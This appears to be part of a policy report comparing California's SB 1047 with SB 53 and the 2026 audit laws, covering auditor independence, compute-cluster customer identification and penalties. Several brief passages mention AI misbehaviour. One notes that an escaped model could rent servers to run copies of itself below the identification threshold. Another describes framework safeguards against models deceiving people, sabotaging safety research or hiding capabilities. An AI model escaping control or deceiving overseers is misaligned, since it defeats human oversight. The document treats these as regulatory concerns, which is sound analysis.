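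Developers have a modest incentive to take part. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit of that system as relevant but not conclusive if the audit met an identified standard. McNerney's original proposal offered a much stronger incentive, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes as civil immunity for harms from AI that a private body had certified. A later version, described in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have set up a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards. Both the immunity and the commission were eventually dropped.

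AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so a check on a company's compliance with SB 53 would qualify. The auditor must describe any deficiencies and whether the company followed its internal safety standards within the audit's scope. It must also disclose gaps in the evidence or access it had, which would make it harder to pass off a superficial audit as a thorough one.

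In some respects, AB 1405 specifies the audit report better than SB 1047 did, but the report goes to the company that paid for it, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. An auditor that breaks the rules risks removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General.

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that running the register could cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill. Under the final law, fees from auditors are meant to cover the reasonable cost.

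The table sets the two lost audit requirements beside what the 2026 laws provide.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 draft, July 2025 | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, from 2026 | Large developers, from 2030 | No |
| What the auditor checks | All of section 22603 | Substantial compliance with the developer's protocol | Whatever the parties agree |
| What the state receives | Redacted report; full version on request | High-level summary | No audit results as a matter of course |
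| Rules for auditors | State regulations due by 2027 | Penalties for non-compliance | State criteria by 2028; registration from 2029 |

At the signing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405 and chaired the committee that had put audits into SB 53, told CBS News that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". Under these laws, developers may still assess themselves. The state has built the supply side of an audit system, with qualified people, independence rules and a complaints procedure. If a later law makes audits compulsory, California will not have to start from scratch.

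### Illinois, New York and the companies' pledges

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, two years before the clause California deleted would have required them. The biggest AI companies sell across the country, so an Illinois audit may examine many of the same people and records that a Californian one would have. SB 813 directs California's Government Operations Agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable, including by accepting audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. But an auditor under Illinois law checks compliance with Illinois law, and California's Attorney General would still need to obtain the findings.

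The July 2025 Assembly analysis compared SB 53 with an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, so the comparison is poor evidence of what New York finally enacted. The analysis described the RAISE Act as requiring independent audits and called this arguably its most significant difference from SB 53. *Trust but Verify* counts both California and New York among the states that have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53.

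In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. In one way these commitments go beyond SB 1047, whose auditor might have visited only once a year. An evaluator who is there every week can notice that a test has been cut short while there is still time to repeat it.

The company still decides which embedded evaluators to admit and what they may see, and it can end the arrangement. Even if it wrote a pledge into its SB 53 framework, the pledge would bind it only until the next revision. SB 1047 would have given auditors a statutory right to the material they needed and required them to produce a report that the developer could not keep private.

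At the end of that month, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that includes internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its main value may be as evidence that outside audits are feasible, because companies that agreed to them in the accord will find it harder to tell California lawmakers that they can't be done.

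### Missing standards and scarce auditors

The most common objection to mandatory audits is that the field is too young. Commenters on the Working Group's draft in early 2025 said that the market for third-party evaluation was immature, standards were lacking, measurement methods were poorly developed, and evaluators had trouble getting access to models. The Legislature conceded part of this in 2026, since AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

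However, these comments were mostly about evaluating models, which some commenters called an "audit". The science of measuring dangerous capabilities is unsettled, but checking whether a company ran a test it had promised, or whether someone reviewed its access logs, requires much less new science. The objection is therefore strongest against the parts of SB 1047's audit that required judgement about reasonable care and unreasonable risk, and weakest against the audit that the Legislature struck from SB 53, which mostly compared a company's conduct with its own document.

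Auditors are scarce, but demand for them would have been small. Transformer expected SB 53's main duties to fall on a handful of very large companies. Even a dozen developers would need only a dozen audits a year, though these would still be hard to staff because people who understand frontier models can usually earn more by building them.

The argument is also somewhat circular. Few firms will train AI auditors until audits are required, and legislators will not require audits until there are more auditors. The July analysis proposed that the state break this circle by announcing the requirement more than four years ahead. An immature market was a good reason to choose 2030 over 2026, but it gave the state little reason to set no date at all.

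Financial auditing offers some support for this, since audits were required first and the standards improved afterward, partly through failure. Congress required independent audits of companies selling shares to the public in the 1930s. The American accounting profession did not formally adopt its generally accepted auditing standards until the late 1940s, after a scandal at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, whose auditors had not physically inspected inventory that turned out not to exist.

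The comparison is limited because accountants in the 1930s already had a profession and a common way of keeping books, while AI developers have no equivalent of a balanced ledger for risks. Learning through failure is also a poor plan when the failure might be a catastrophe. Early AI audits would probably have missed things, and an official-looking report might have reassured people more than it should have. AB 1405's requirement to state an audit's limitations would help with that, and SB 1047 had nothing as specific.

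### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

SB 1047 would have had developers choose and pay their own auditors. Those auditors would have had a reason to be lenient, because losing even one client in a market of a dozen would hurt their business.

The accounting profession has the same problem and has never fully solved it. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their auditors, but the Act created a public board to inspect auditing firms, banned those firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors.

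Like Sarbanes-Oxley, SB 1047 required senior officers to sign statements of compliance and outside auditors to examine internal controls, but it provided no inspectors to check the auditors. The bill required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations ensuring the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. It left the content of those regulations to the agency, which could have written strict rules on independence. The bill's fines might not have deterred a large auditing firm.

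The 2026 laws are more detailed. SB 813 lets a verification organisation charge market rates but not accept payment that depends on its conclusions. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from assigning people who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. It also forbids individual auditors to negotiate for a job there during the audit. They can start negotiating as soon as the audit ends, though an earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months before taking a job.

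An outside auditor is still less independent than a government inspector. But the realistic alternative under SB 53 is a company checking itself, and its employees depend on it for their income far more than an outside firm does. The financial precedent also suggests that changing who appoints the auditor can reduce the conflict of interest, which is one reason the November 2026 recommendations raised the possibility of the state assigning auditors.

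### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Audits would have given outsiders access to some of the most valuable information in the industry. A careless or dishonest auditor could pass a training method to a competitor. A foreign intelligence service would want an auditor's detailed list of weaknesses in a laboratory's security, and might find a small auditing firm easier to break into than the laboratory itself.

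SB 1047 protected confidential information better against publication than against theft. It allowed redactions and exempted the full reports from public records requests, but it placed no cybersecurity duty on auditors, though its regulations might have added one. SB 813 does require the agency to consider security lapses when it decides whether to suspend a verification organisation. An early version of AB 1405 prohibited auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances, but the final text leaves the matter to contracts, professional codes and any standards the agency adopts later.

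The danger depends a good deal on what the auditor needs. Someone checking compliance can read logs, test records and minutes on the company's premises and computers, and doesn't need to take away a copy of the model. Deep technical testing may require closer access to the weights. AI companies already give sensitive access to cloud providers, contractors and outside testers, and manage the risk by limiting what each can see. SB 1047 similarly entitled the auditor to unredacted material only "as necessary" for the audit.

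## What would know-your-customer rules for computing clusters have caught?

SB 1047's audits, shutdown plans and safety protocols would have worked only if developers admitted that the bill covered them. Section 22604 would have put duties on the companies that rent out computing power, which might know about a large training run that its developer had not disclosed. They would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model, much as banks must identify their customers under "know-your-customer" rules so that criminals cannot move money anonymously.

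### The operator's duties

The duties would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster, defined as a set of machines that could be used to train AI, could together perform at least 10^20 operations per second, and were connected, directly or through one another, by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, so slowly connected servers are much less useful for training. The definition closely followed one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but the order counted only machines in a single data centre.

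The text the California Legislature passed required operators to have written policies for these large customers. The operator had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- validate the information and repeat the assessment before each use, if the customer repeatedly used computing on that scale;
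- keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the date and time of each access;
- keep appropriate records of all this for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request;
- be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The shutdown duty would have let cluster operators stop a model without its developer's help, which could matter if the developer refused to act or had lost control of its systems. The bill set no conditions for a shutdown, so the operator would have decided when to carry one out, unless a court ordered it.

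The bill also did not tell the operator what to do with its assessment, so an operator that concluded its customer was training a covered model could have kept serving that customer without telling the state. The Attorney General could have asked for records, but would first have needed a reason to ask. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that operators would not have had to hand over the customer records themselves. The bill is less clear, because "appropriate records of actions taken under this section" could include them.

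An operator that broke these rules would have faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for each later one. Fines for related violations were capped at $10 million, which would have taken about a hundred violations to reach. Unlike the penalties on developers, these fines did not depend on harm or an imminent threat. A $50,000 fine is only 0.05% of a $100 million computing contract, so a court order to comply would probably have worried a large cloud company more.

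### How many chips make a cluster?

The number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on how many bits the chip uses to represent each number. An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them reach the threshold. It is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough. Nvidia's newer GB200 systems are roughly two and a half times as fast per chip, so they would need about 40,000 chips with 16-bit numbers or about 20,000 with 8-bit numbers.

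SB 1047 did not specify a numerical precision. The operator of 60,000 H100s could have counted 16-bit operations and claimed to be exempt, while the Attorney General could have counted 8-bit operations and concluded that the rules applied. The words "theoretical maximum" support the Attorney General's reading, because they suggest the fastest rate the hardware can reach.

Several clusters had passed the threshold at either precision before 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus cluster in Tennessee in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, almost exactly the number needed to reach the threshold at 16 bits, and had about doubled the number of chips by 2025. Amazon's Project Rainier, built for Anthropic, had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by late 2025, enough for about three times the threshold at 16 bits.

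A cluster exactly at the threshold would have to run at its theoretical peak the whole time to perform 10^26 operations in 11.6 days. In a real training run, chips spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the peak, a plausible rate for a large run, the same work takes about 29 days.

A cluster slightly below the threshold could train a covered model almost as quickly as one just above it, but its operator would have had no duties under section 22604. At 16-bit precision and 40% of peak, 90,000 H100s would take about 32 days. Even 10,000 H100s could finish in less than ten months. The operator would have had to identify a customer renting those 10,000 chips for that long only if they were part of a cluster above the threshold.

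### Known and unknown customers

Section 22604 would have applied only when a computing cluster had a customer. A developer that trained its models in its own data centres, as xAI does at Colossus, would have had no operator checking on it, though it would still have had all of a developer's duties. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing, so the rule would have covered their suppliers, though Amazon already knew that Anthropic was its customer.

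The rule would have made the most difference when the buyer was unfamiliar. Even then, few operators would sell this much computing to someone they knew nothing about. Performing 10^26 operations on H100s at 40% of peak takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. An operator would want to know that a customer could pay that bill, but it might care less about who was behind the company that signed the contract or what the customer was training.

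US export controls restrict sales of the best chips to China, which gives Chinese AI companies a particular reason to rent them. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech got access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal was reportedly worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer.

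SB 1047 would not have caught that deal, even if the servers had been in California. The chips were in GB200 systems, and 2,300 such chips provide only about 6% of the threshold speed at 16-bit precision. The rule would have caught a much bigger purchase by a similar company if the company gave its real name. Operators would have had to establish the customer's identity and source of payment, but the bill did not expressly require them to find out who owned the customer, so a front company with a genuine bank account might have passed.

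Section 22604 would also have done little to catch someone who had stolen a finished model. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a thief could rent enough without coming near the amount that would have triggered the checks. The same is true of a model that escaped its developer's control and rented servers to run copies of itself.

### Splitting the work and leaving California

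A buyer who wanted to avoid the checks could have split a training run between providers. Suppose a company performs 6×10^25 operations on one provider's cluster, saves the partly trained model, and finishes with another 6×10^25 operations on a second provider's cluster. The total exceeds 10^26 operations, but neither provider has supplied that much. The saved model has to be moved only once, so the two clusters would not need a fast connection. Training on both at once is harder because the clusters have to keep exchanging updates, though some methods reduce how often they do so.

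SB 1047 did not require operators to compare customer lists or add up purchases from different providers. A company that trained a covered model on computing power bought from several providers would still have had all the developer's duties in section 22603, but the state would have had no independent way to find out about the model.

Buyers could also have gone to an operator beyond California's reach. Section 22604 had no explicit geographical limit, and most large American cloud companies do business in the state. But courts generally presume that a state's laws do not apply to conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly intended them to. The hardest case for California would have been a Texas company renting out a data centre in Texas to a customer in Singapore. An operator in Malaysia with no Californian business could probably have ignored the rule.

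### The federal customer-identification proposal

The federal government can regulate cloud companies throughout the country, and it had begun to do so before SB 1047 existed. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed identification rules for "infrastructure as a service", or renting out computing over the internet (*Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, BIS, 2024). The rules would have required American providers and their American resellers to verify foreign customers' identities under a written programme, according to *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024).

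The federal proposal was broader than section 22604 in some ways. It applied to foreign customers buying ordinary cloud services as well as those training huge models, and it required reporting certain transactions to the government, which SB 1047 did not. But it did not cover American customers, whom SB 1047 treated the same as foreign ones.

The Commerce Department never completed the rule. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed it as a proposal, and FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no matching final rule. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump's administration revoked one of them, Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. The other, a 2021 order on malicious foreign use of American cloud services, was still part of the national emergency that Trump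 extended for another year in 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). A future administration could therefore build on the 2021 order to revive the identification rules.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Federal policy then moved towards export controls. BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could use chips abroad that it could not buy. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 on 12 January 2026 for a bill to give the agency power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November.

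BIS acted without it, through an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so SB 1047's threshold for a cluster was more than 130 times higher. The INF Tech deal would have exceeded the federal limit several times over.

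The federal rule also deals with some of the ways around section 22604. It counts "linked data centers" that share computing or workloads as one, and it covers access through intermediaries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

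But the rule depends on who the customer is, and hardly at all on how dangerous the model is. A reckless start-up from California or France can rent as much computing as it likes. The rule is also aimed at "overseas data centers", a phrase quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), so it seems not to cover a Chinese company renting a cluster inside California. Section 22604 would have required the operator to identify both the start-up and the Chinese company if they bought enough computing.

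The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to regulate remote access. A company challenging the rule could cite that support against the agency.

### Privacy and cost

Identity checks create records that somebody can misuse or steal. Section 22604 would have made operators log every time a large customer connected, and an engineer's internet address can reveal where and when that person works. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the technology industry expects the federal bill to raise compliance costs and possibly cause privacy problems through closer monitoring.

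SB 1047 partly addressed the privacy concerns. Section 22604(c) let operators require corporate contact details in place of an individual's, and the checks applied only to customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, so a student renting a few chips would not have been affected. Commercial secrecy was a more serious problem, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models as well as rent out computing. A start-up would have had to explain its purpose to a company that might be its competitor, and section 22604 did not restrict what the operator could do with the answer. The bill also did not exempt operators' records from public records requests.

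i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the federal proposal did not make clear what an adequate identification programme involved, ignored how little some providers can find out about their customers, and set no workable standard for reporting. These were strong objections to a rule that covered foreign customers of every size. They are weaker against section 22604, because an operator would have had few customers spending $100 million and could have afforded to check each one carefully.

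The complaint about vagueness applies here too. SB 1047 would have required operators to assess a customer's intentions but did not specify how. Operators can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but they often cannot see what the customer is running and have promised not to inspect it. Many would probably have asked the customer and recorded the answer. A customer could have lied, although a false written statement would have been useful evidence later.

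### Who sees a large training run now?

SB 53 places no duties on cluster operators. A frontier developer does not have to announce that it is training a model or plans to. If the developer has little revenue and keeps the model for its own use, it does not have to publish a transparency report or send the state a summary of the risks. California might learn about the model only from a whistleblower, a journalist or a report of a critical safety incident.

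Cloud companies still see their own customers' purchases and can investigate suspicious ones, but California does not require them to. According to ABP Live, Nvidia has indicated that it will not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, but this is a commercial policy that Nvidia can change. BIS will learn about some overseas data centres through licence applications. If an unknown American company rents a cluster in California, the operator may be the only outsider who knows that a large training run is under way, and state law does not require the operator to ask what the run is for.

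## How do the penalties of SB 1047 and SB 53 compare?

SB 1047's fines would have been much larger than SB 53's, but the Attorney General could have sought them only if a violation had done harm or imminently threatened public safety. SB 53's fines are small, but they apply even when a violation does no harm. SB 1047 would also have allowed damages and court orders, which could have cost a developer far more than the fine.

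### SB 1047's fine

Section 22606(a)(1) of the text the California Legislature passed applied to violations from 1 January 2026. It allowed a fine on a developer whose violation:

- killed or physically harmed somebody;
- harmed property;
- caused the theft or misappropriation of property;
- posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

SB 1047 set the maximum penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for any later violation. The cost was based on average cloud prices at the time of training and excluded salaries, data and running the finished model. The bill normally covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, so the maximum for a first violation would usually have been above $10 million. A company that became a developer by fine-tuning someone else's model might have faced a lower maximum,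 because the bill didn't specify whether the cost of the original training counted.

Under SB 1047, a developer that broke one of its duties could have been fined if the violation caused any injury or property damage, even though the duties were mostly about the risk of critical harms (mass casualties or $500 million of damage). Suppose a developer neglected its safeguards against attacks on power grids, and a criminal used its model to break into a small utility and do $2 million of damage. If the model cost $1 billion to train, the Attorney General could have asked for a fine of up to $100 million.

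A court could have imposed less than the maximum. The federal and state constitutions prohibit excessive fines, and California's Supreme Court has told judges to consider how blameworthy the defendant was, how the fine compares with the harm and with penalties in similar laws, and whether the defendant can pay. SB 1047 itself contained no guidance on choosing an amount below the maximum.

SB 1047's fine would not have covered most paperwork failures, because the violation had to cause harm or pose an imminent threat. Failing to publish a safety protocol or hire an auditor would rarely have injured anyone by itself. The bill also did not define "imminent", so a developer could have argued that a danger some months away did not qualify.

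The bill also did not explain how to count violations. Suppose a developer trained a model without a shutdown capability, wrote no protocol and released the model despite an unreasonable risk, and each failure contributed to the same accident. If a court counted these as a first violation and two subsequent ones, the fines could have reached 70% of the computing cost. A developer's fines had no overall cap, unlike those on cluster operators and auditors.

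### Damages, court orders and corporate structure

SB 1047's other remedies would have been available for any violation, even one that caused no harm. The Attorney General could have asked for an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something, or for a declaration of what the law required. The bill also allowed damages, punitive damages, legal costs and any other relief the court considered appropriate.

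The obvious remedy was a court order to publish a missing protocol or to hold back a dangerous model. An order to hold back a model could have been much more expensive than a fine. A company that earns $20 billion a year from a model loses about $770 million in revenue if a court keeps the model off the market for two weeks. If the company ignores the order, it is in contempt of court, and a judge can jail the people responsible.

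SB 1047 did not make clear whose losses the Attorney General could recover damages for. The clearest case was the state's own costs, such as emergency services or repairs to a public hospital. The bill directed penalties into a state law-enforcement fund but did not mention passing damages on to victims, which suggests that victims would usually have had to bring their own lawsuits.

Punitive damages punish the defendant and come on top of compensation. SB 1047 referred to California's ordinary rule for them, which requires clear and convincing evidence of "oppression, fraud, or malice". Malice can include a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. An honest misjudgement of a risk would not have met that test, but executives might have met it if they released a model after reading that it could guide a novice through making a weapon.

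Section 22606(c) of SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that passed a developer's liability to its users. For example, an AI company might require business customers, in its terms of service, to reimburse it for any penalty, and small customers have little power to refuse. Developers could still have bought ordinary insurance, since an insurer takes on risk in exchange for a premium, not for access to the model.

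The same subdivision of SB 1047 addressed companies that use a subsidiary to avoid liability. For example, a group worth $30 billion could place its model in a subsidiary with $50 million in assets and let the subsidiary go bankrupt after a disaster. SB 1047 would have required courts to hold the affiliates jointly liable, as far as the law allowed, if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. Courts can already disregard a corporate shell in some circumstances, but they are reluctant to do so. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue when deciding which developers are large, but it does not make the affiliates jointly liable.

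### SB 53's fine

Section 22757.15 of SB 53, in the text on GovBuddy, allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation if a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish or send the state a compliant document that the law requires;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance;
- fails to report an incident as required;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

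The amount depends on how severe the violation is. There is no minimum, no increase for repeat offenders and no adjustment for inflation.

Under SB 53, the state does not have to prove that anyone was harmed or about to be harmed. If a developer publishes a misleading summary of its risk assessment and no accident follows, SB 53 allows a fine, whereas SB 1047 did not. This is an advantage because most breaches of a safety law cause no harm, and a regulator would prefer to punish them before one leads to disaster.

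SB 53 does not define a "violation" either. If a company's framework promises weekly reviews of its access logs and nobody does them for six months, a court might find one violation or 26, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $26 million. Some statutes settle this by counting each day of non-compliance as a separate violation.

Under SB 53, good faith is a defence only to making a misleading statement. A company that honestly misreads its own framework and releases a model without a promised safeguard still breaks the law, although a court would probably consider the breach less severe.

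### A worked example

Suppose two developers each have $20 billion in annual revenue. One trained its model with just over $100 million of computing, enough for SB 1047 to apply, and the other with $1 billion. Each breaks the law in a way that causes $500 million of harm. The table gives the maximum fine for one violation.

| | Maximum fine | Share of the harm | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
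|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, $100 million model, first violation | $10 million | 2% | 0.05% | 4 hours |
| SB 1047, $100 million model, repeat | $30 million | 6% | 0.15% | 13 hours |
| SB 1047, $1 billion model, first violation | $100 million | 20% | 0.5% | 1.8 days |
| SB 1047, $1 billion model, repeat | $300 million | 60% | 1.5% | 5.5 days |
| SB 53, either model, any violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% | 26 minutes |

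A developer would have to commit 100 separate violations of SB 53, each fined at the maximum, to match SB 1047's fine for a first violation with the $1 billion model. But even SB 1047's fines are small compared with the revenue of a company this size, and the fines under both bills are smaller than the harm.

A court could also award damages. Compensation for the whole $500 million would be 50 times the first fine for the cheaper model and five times the first fine for the more expensive one. The court could add punitive damages, which the US Supreme Court has held should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The Supreme Court has also suggested that a one-to-one ratio may be the limit when the compensation is already substantial. At that ratio, the developer of the $1 billion model might have paid $500 million in compensation, $500 million in punitive damages and a $100 million fine.

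Most of that $1.1 billion does not depend on SB 1047. Victims can already sue a careless developer for damages, including punitive damages. The vetoed bill would have added the fine and let the Attorney General sue as well, claiming the state's losses and possibly other people's in the same case.

SB 1047 based its fines on the cost of training the model, which is easy to calculate but only loosely related to the model's danger or the company's wealth. A company that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would have faced a smaller fine. Fines set as a percentage of revenue would have affected large companies more evenly, but a start-up with a frontier model and almost no sales would have paid almost nothing.

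### Why liability falls short for catastrophes

Fines have the same limit as negligence claims, since a company cannot pay more than it is worth. For example, a company worth $20 billion might have the option of spending $500 million on a precaution that removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $200 billion of damage. The precaution would save the public $2 billion on average. But the accident can cost the company at most $20 billion, so the precaution would save the company only $200 million on average, and a company that cared only about money would not buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shareholders have even less to fear, because they can lose only what they invested.

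Causation is also hard to prove. An attacker may have used several models, a textbook and an experienced accomplice. The person suing has to identify the model and show both that it contributed enough to the harm and that the precaution the developer left out would have made a difference.

Payment can also come very late. Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers in 2000 over lead paint in California homes, and the companies settled in 2019. After 19 years, a settlement can still pay for removing old paint, but it can do much less to remedy the harm from a biological attack.

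Liability is still useful. In the example above, the threat of bankruptcy gives the company a reason to spend $200 million on safety, which is too little but far more than a $1 million fine would justify. Many precautions also protect against both small and large accidents. If a company monitors its agents properly because it fears lawsuits over ordinary break-ins, it may also catch an agent that is about to do something much worse.

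Compulsory insurance, which neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required, is one proposed way to close the gap. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the company and charge more for poor safeguards, and the premium makes the company pay for some of the risk in advance. Congress requires something similar of nuclear plant operators, who must buy private insurance and contribute to a common pool after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, but Congress also limited the operators' liability to about that amount, so the scheme does not cover the worst cases. AI insurers would have far less accident data than nuclear insurers do, and a single flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders at once.

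In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes another remedy, punitive damages for near misses, which are accidents that did limited harm but could easily have done much more. Suppose an incident causes $10 million of damage but had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion. The developer exposed the public to an expected loss of about $1 billion, but under ordinary compensation it would pay only $10 million. Punitive damages could make it pay the rest while it was still solvent.

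Existing law makes this difficult. A $1 billion award would be 100 times the compensation, well beyond the usual limit, though the Supreme Court has sometimes let judges consider potential harm as well as actual harm. California also requires malice, fraud or oppression. SB 1047 kept that requirement, which Weil would drop for this purpose. Insurance would not help a company, because California does not allow insurers to pay punitive damages.

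SB 1047's fine would have applied to a violation that posed an imminent threat, even if nobody was harmed and nobody had acted with malice. A developer that nearly caused a disaster with a model that cost $1 billion to train could have been fined $100 million. Under SB 53, the developer would pay at most $1 million per violation for the same near miss, and nothing if it had kept to its framework, met its reporting duties and made no misleading statements.

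### Can a court order a company to comply with SB 53?

SB 53 provides for court orders only in whistleblower cases, and Section 22757.15 mentions only fines. But California's Unfair Competition Law, a much older and broader statute, prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Under its "unlawful" branch, a breach of almost any other law is also a breach of the Unfair Competition Law. The Attorney General can then ask for an injunction and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

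The Attorney General can probably get an injunction for a breach of SB 53 under the Unfair Competition Law. That law adds its remedies to those in other statutes unless the other statute expressly provides otherwise. Section 5(c) of SB 53 instead states that the Act does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law".

A developer could reply that the Legislature authorised injunctions for whistleblowers but chose only a fine for everything else. It could also cite section 22757.15(b), which allows only the Attorney General to sue for the penalty "described in this section". That wording restricts who can collect the $1 million fine, but does not mention injunctions or penalties under other laws. The developer's argument would be stronger against a district attorney, who can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Courts have not yet settled either point for SB 53.

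Section 22757.15 of SB 53 does not apply to small frontier developers, but the Unfair Competition Law has no revenue threshold. A start-up that concealed a critical safety incident could therefore still face an injunction and the $2,500 penalty.

The smaller penalty can still produce a large total, because courts have some freedom in counting violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising law. If an AI company's misleading safety statement reached a million customers, a state lawyer could similarly argue that it involved many violations.

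An injunction based on a breach of SB 53 can enforce only what SB 53 requires. It could order a company to carry out the tests in its framework, publish a missing report or correct a false statement, but not to run better tests than the framework promises. Under SB 1047, an injunction could have enforced the duty of reasonable care, the annual audit and the ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk. California therefore lost less of the power to issue orders than the text of SB 53 suggests, and the greater loss was in the duties that orders could enforce.

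### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required.

OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework called for special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said required the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to act on their own over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safety report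 published with the model had clarified it.

The group answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but did not announce an investigation.

The dispute was over the meaning of a few words in OpenAI's own framework. SB 53 does not specify who resolves such an ambiguity. A court would have to decide whether the safety report explained the existing promise or changed it. If it changed the promise, OpenAI should have published a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. If SB 1047 had been law, the Attorney General could have asked whether releasing the model without those safeguards was reasonable, whatever the framework's wording.

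### California's suit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack led to much stronger action. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) refers to the industry's compliance with California laws in general and does not mention SB 53. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

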